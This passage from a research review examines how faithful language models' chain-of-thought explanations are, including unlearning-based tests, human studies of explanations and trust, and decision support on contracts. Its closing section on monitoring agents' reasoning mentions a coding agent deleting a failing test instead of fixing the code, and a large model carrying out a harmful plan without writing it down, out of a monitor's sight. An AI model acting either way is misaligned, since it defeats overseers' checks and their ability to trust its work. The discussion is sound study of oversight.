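For the 8B model, unlearning an irrelevant sentence had about 60% as much effect as unlearning the real one. In one case, the model was asked which object best illustrates the refraction of light, and it chose eyeglasses over mirrors, a silver bowl and television sets. Its reasoning ended by calling eyeglasses a great example of an object that refracts light. Unlearning that sentence changed the answer, but so did unlearning a sentence about how things can take years or decades to decompose naturally, so the first change is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems on its own.

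High specificity does not rule out such accidents. It measures how often unlearning changes the answer to some other question, and Tutek and colleagues accepted a rate of about 5%. But the hard score counts a change after unlearning any sentence in the chain. If each sentence had a 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, and the accidents were independent, a chain of five sentences would have a 23% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). Mitsuhashi and colleagues counted a change after any of the five training passes for each sentence, which adds chances for an accident. They also found that longer chains raised the scores for both the real sentences and the controls.

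The controls also weaken the comparison with inserted mistakes. On ARC-Challenge, irrelevant sentences changed 22.3% of the 8B model's answers, more than the 16.2% that changed when Tutek and colleagues inserted mistakes into the text. Subtracting the irrelevant-sentence rate from FUR's score leaves 18.3%, so most of FUR's lead on that dataset disappears. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate runs and the mistake test has no control.

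Mitsuhashi and colleagues were cautious about this subtraction. Some irrelevant sentences may alter the parameters more than others. A model may also be able to infer a sentence from its shuffled words, in which case the second control removes some relevant knowledge. Accidental and genuine effects can also occur on the same question. If the two were independent in the 8B model, genuine effects would occur on about 18% of questions, compared with the 14.2% that subtraction gives.

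For the two smaller models, erasing the real sentence changed more answers than either control did on all four datasets. FUR therefore detects something specific to the content of the reasoning, but the raw hard score is too high to serve as a lower bound. As the eyeglasses case illustrates, a single changed answer also does not prove that a particular chain of thought is faithful.

The result for the 70B model is harder to interpret. The gap between the real sentence and the controls nearly vanished on average, and on StrategyQA the controls changed more answers than the real sentence did (29.7% against 25.0%). Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggested that larger models have more alternative routes to an answer, so losing one piece of knowledge matters less, but left this for later work. They also reused the 8B model's training settings for the 70B model, and settings chosen for the larger model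 might have given a different result.

### Which cases the method covers

FUR excludes every question on which the chain of thought changes the model's answer. Tutek and colleagues needed this restriction because they test direct answers, and they hypothesized that a model reasons the same way with and without a chain of thought if it gives the same answer. The excluded cases are often those in which the model relies most on the written reasoning. On the sports questions, for instance, a chain of thought raised Phi-3 mini's accuracy from 61% to 79%, so its answer must have changed on at least 18% of them.

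All the questions were in English and multiple-choice, a format that makes it easy to see how probability moves between answers. Tutek and colleagues thought the scores would also work for longer responses, but did not test this. They avoided arithmetic because facts are easier to unlearn than procedures. That leaves out much of the step-by-step calculation people use chains of thought for, including the algebra problems where Lanham and colleagues had found that the text mattered most.

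The method also requires retraining the model, so outside researchers cannot apply it to models that companies offer only through an online service. Newer reasoning models are harder to test because they may write thousands of words before answering, and FUR must unlearn each sentence separately. Even with short chains, unlearning took about two and a half hours per model and dataset, and the full set of checks took nearly eighteen. To reduce computation, Tutek and colleagues tried a form of training that adjusts far fewer parameters. On 30 questions from each of two datasets, it matched or exceeded the original hard scores. They suggested saving more time by first predicting which sentences matter most and unlearning only those.

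## Do plausible explanations help people judge and oversee a model?

Someone who uses a language model at work usually cannot retrain it to test its reasoning. They see an answer and an explanation, and must decide whether to accept the answer. Several of Marasović's papers study how people judge explanations or decide when to rely on a model.

### What studies with people measure

Researchers can ask people whether an explanation is convincing, which measures its plausibility. They can also test whether it helps people predict what the model will do (*simulatability*) or make better decisions in a realistic task. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that explanations affect simulatability and decisions differently.

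Of the three, only simulatability is much help in judging faithfulness. An accurate account of how a model reaches its answers should help people predict its answers to new inputs, so an explanation that regularly leads them to expect the wrong answer is suspect. But good predictions don't prove faithfulness, since the highlighted punctuation marks in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system would help users predict its errors even though they are unfaithful.

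### Ratings of plausibility

In 2022, people could still easily tell that models' explanations were worse than human ones. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2022) gave models only a few examples of explained answers and asked annotators to judge the explanations the models produced. Those from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, averaged at most 51% plausibility, against 76% for human-written ones. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. If newer models have closed the gap, their explanations have become more convincing but not necessarily more faithful.

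Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues later compared human ratings with a measure of faithfulness in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, the February 2025 version of their unlearning paper. They took 100 reasoning steps written by two Llama models on two datasets. Fifteen volunteers, all master's or doctoral students familiar with NLP, saw each step within its chain of thought and rated how well it supported the model's answer, from "not supportive at all" to "fully supportive".

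The ratings had a correlation of 0.15 with the soft score, which measures how much the answer's probability fell after unlearning the step. With 100 steps, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. The correlation rose to 0.27 when Tutek and colleagues left out the steps whose unlearning had made the model more confident in its original answer, but the soft score still accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the ratings (0.27²).

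Tutek and colleagues concluded that people do not find the steps that matter most to the model plausible. But the weak correlation they found doesn't show that those steps received low ratings, because the correlation would also have been weak if people had rated nearly every step as supportive. Only one person rated each step, so the study cannot measure how much people agree, and inconsistent ratings would also weaken the correlation. The abstract of the version published at EMNLP omits the claim about plausibility.

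Whether a step "supports the answer" is also a narrow measure of plausibility. The statement that Eminem is a skilled rapper is believable and a natural way to start an argument about his mathematical ability, but alone it gives little support to the answer "no". A final step that only restates the answer might seem fully supportive while explaining nothing. A better test would ask people whether the whole explanation is convincing and, separately, which steps they think the answer depends on.

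Tutek and colleagues suggested that models may need special training to make their reasoning more plausible to people. If that training rewarded only what people find convincing, it could widen the gap between plausibility and faithfulness.

### Predicting when a model will fail

People can learn to anticipate a model's errors without an explanation of each answer. Mozannar and colleagues taught people to recognize the kinds of questions GPT-3.5 tends to get wrong, but the lessons did not improve people's accuracy when they answered MMLU benchmark questions with the model's help. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), including Marasović, later argued that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may correctly judge that the model will fail on a question and still not know the answer.

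They repeated the experiment with 20 participants, recruited from NLP doctoral students and their friends. For each of 20 questions, participants recorded whether they would use the model. They then studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and answered the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). No comparison group saw the questions twice without studying the descriptions, so some of the gain could have come from familiarity with the questions.

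The lessons also misled people on some subjects. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Stringham and colleagues found that participants seemed to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them.

The study addresses over-reliance but did not test whether a model's explanations reduce it. In a more relevant experiment from the same paper, Stringham and colleagues tested automatic methods for finding patterns in a model's errors, with and without its chains of thought. On math problems, adding the chains of thought sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Where it hurt, the methods tended to produce general remarks about complexity or the number of steps instead of naming the mathematical concepts that caused trouble.

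### Making decisions with a model's help

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, including Marasović, wanted to test explanations on tasks people might use a model for. They first reviewed 53 datasets from research on explanations. A suitable dataset had to have a real application, realistic inputs, and a task that takes people effort or that they do badly. Only 17 met these conditions. CommonsenseQA, the source of the questions in CoS-E, failed because people don't need a model to answer questions such as what a waiter will do at the end of a meal.

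They also wanted tasks in which a mistake could do more than minor harm. Six of the 17 qualified, but two of those had data problems, which left four. One is ContractNLI, where the task is to decide whether a non-disclosure agreement supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

The final condition was that the model be good enough to be worth consulting but not so good that people have nothing to add. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5 on ContractNLI. It reached an F1 score of 89.8 out of 100, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

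For the main study, the researchers recruited 35 to 40 people for each of five conditions and collected 1,108 judgments. After an attention check, each participant saw up to six contracts and had seven minutes to judge each statement. To discourage participants from copying the model, the researchers made them wait before seeing its prediction and spend at least 90 seconds on each case.

In the simplest condition, participants could see the model's prediction and its confidence. The second condition added a "don't know" option, a fictional job and a record of "their" past decisions. The third also told them the correct answer after each decision. The last two added an explanation, which participants saw only after making a first judgment, so that the researchers could observe its effect. In one, the explanation was highlighted words in the contract, and in the other it was the three training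 examples that had most influenced the model's prediction.

| Condition | F1 points below the model alone | People correct when model correct (%) | People correct when model wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 17.0 | 76.0 | 28.1 |
| With job, record and "don't know" | 18.5 | 77.3 | 14.3 |
| With feedback as well | 10.7 | 84.2 | 26.9 |
| With feedback and highlights | 9.6 | 87.0 | 14.8 |
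| With feedback and training examples | 10.0 | 86.3 | 15.4 |

In every condition, people working with the model did worse than the model alone. Feedback helped them accept more of its correct predictions. Adding explanations made little difference to overall performance, and people caught fewer of the model's mistakes. That last result is uncertain because the model was wrong on only around two dozen of the roughly 220 judgments in each condition. When participants reconsidered their first judgments, highlights did not consistently reduce misplaced trust or misplaced doubt, and sometimes increased them.

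Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues concluded that the model's predictions, with or without explanations, did not let people work faster without losing accuracy. In a small trial without the model, all five participants correctly judged a statement about a short contract, and four did so for a long one. But the main study had no group working under the same time limit without the model, so it is better evidence about the effect of explanations than about whether the predictions saved time.

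The explanations also differed from the self-explanations in Marasović's other work because the researchers did not train the model to write free-text rationales. The dataset has no human-written ones to train on. A fluent rationale might have helped more, or it might have made wrong answers more persuasive. Stringham and colleagues cited earlier evidence that explanations can lead users to trust predictions they shouldn't.

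### Sending only the hard cases to people

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues doubted that adding more information to each prediction would solve the problem. People need to spend enough time on a case to form their own view, and by then they hardly need the model. The researchers instead proposed *deferral*, in which a second model predicts which of the first model's answers are likely to be wrong and passes only those cases to people.

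They estimated the benefit with a smaller study, in which 43 people judged 73 cases that the model had got wrong. The participants knew that the model had probably made a mistake, but their F1 score was only 34.2. If a perfect deferral model sent people the 11.3% of test cases that the model gets wrong, and they still scored only 34.2 on them, the combined score would be 92.6%, compared with 88.7% for the model alone. People would need about 14 hours to review those cases, compared with 123 hours for the whole test set.

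Errors in the dataset may partly explain the low human score. One of the researchers rechecked 29 cases and changed the official answer in 11 of them, which raised participants' score on those cases from 34.9 to 79.4. However, the researcher changed an answer only after agreeing with the participant's reasoning, so the changes could only raise the score.

The larger obstacle is that no good deferral model exists for this task. The best one tested, a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training, found 30% of the wrong answers. If people performed as they did in the smaller study, catching that many errors would add only about 1.2 points to the combined score, before counting any correct answers the model passed to them by mistake.

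Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues suggested that explanations could help a deferral model recognize when a prediction is reliable, but so far explanations have not helped. Adding highlights reduced the share of errors found from 17.5% to 15% for GPT-4o and from 10% to 5% for a Llama 2 model.

People did find some value in the highlights, which often pointed them to the relevant part of the contract even though the model's answer was wrong. The researchers inferred that the model had found the right evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. A reader who takes good evidence as a sign of a good answer would be misled in these cases.

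### Warranted and unwarranted trust

An explanation that makes people trust a model more is useful only if the model deserves that trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines trust in terms of a *contract*, which is something specific the user expects of the model, such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. A model is *trustworthy* with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A user trusts the model if they believe it can and accept the risk of being wrong.

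Trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and *unwarranted* otherwise. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues gave the example of a user who trusts a program because it has an attractive interface. Well-funded programs may have both better interfaces and better models, but making the model worse would leave the interface, and therefore the user's trust, unchanged. The trust is unwarranted even if the model is accurate. To test whether trust is warranted, they proposed measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again.

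The same test applies to a convincing but unfaithful explanation. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan because of the applicant's neighborhood but writes that their income is too low. A loan officer who reads this may trust the model not to discriminate. If engineers changed the model to rely on income, it could write the same sentence and the officer would trust it just as much. The explanation therefore gives the officer no warranted trust in that contract.

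Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues described two sources of warranted trust. *Intrinsic* trust comes from understanding how the model actually reasons and finding that this matches one's idea of good reasoning, so an unfaithful explanation cannot provide it. *Extrinsic* trust comes from the model's behavior, such as its record on a well-designed test. The officer could gain extrinsic trust by checking how the model treats similar applicants from different neighborhoods, without reading any explanations.

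An unfaithful explanation can still support warranted trust in a different contract. In Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, the punctuation marks reliably accompany wrong answers, so a user can rely on them to judge whether an answer is correct, but they wouldn't help the user find out whether the system discriminates.

By this definition, many popular datasets for studying explanations cannot be used to measure trust. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues argued that trust requires risk, and people risk nothing by accepting a model's answer to a question they can easily answer themselves. They listed CoS-E and E-SNLI, whose inputs average 28 and 16 words or word pieces, among the tasks that involve too little effort and risk.

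Marasović returned to the subject in 2023. The University of Utah lists an April talk, whose title is a question about what it means to offer an explanation method as a way to increase trust in AI, and an October keynote, *Challenges in Fostering (Dis)Trust in AI*. Class Central outlines a Utah lecture with a similar title, *Challenges in Fostering Trust and Distrust in AI Systems*, but does not name the speaker. Most of the lecture's topics concern extrinsic evidence, including shortcuts in benchmarks and unreliable tests of robustness.

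### Reading a model's reasoning to monitor it

In the abstract of a February 2026 University of Arizona talk, *Faithfulness of LLM Reasoning and Its Open Questions*, Marasović suggested asking "when unfaithfulness actually matters" as well as how faithful a model's reasoning is. She noted that people manage to work together despite imperfect insight into their own thinking. She added that chains of thought have become far longer and now guide *agents*, systems that carry out actions and revise their plans over long periods.

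A person or another model can monitor those chains of thought by reading them for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts a definition of *monitorability* as how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether a hint influenced an answer or whether the model used a certain theorem.

Monitorability is a narrower requirement than full faithfulness. If a coding agent writes that it will delete a failing test instead of fixing the program, a monitor can catch the problem even if the rest of the reasoning is incomplete or inaccurate. A mostly accurate chain of thought doesn't help the monitor much if it omits the fact the monitor needs. Monitorability is also easier to check than faithfulness, because researchers can compare the monitor's prediction with what the agent did, but they have no independent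 record of the model's reasoning to compare with its chain of thought.

Monitoring can also fail for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, one of which is that the monitor catches the harm. A weak monitor may miss a problem even if the reasoning reveals it.

Monitoring is harder still if, as Bentham and colleagues suggested, a large model can use information without writing it down. A model that doesn't need to write out a harmful plan may carry it out without leaving any text for a monitor to read.
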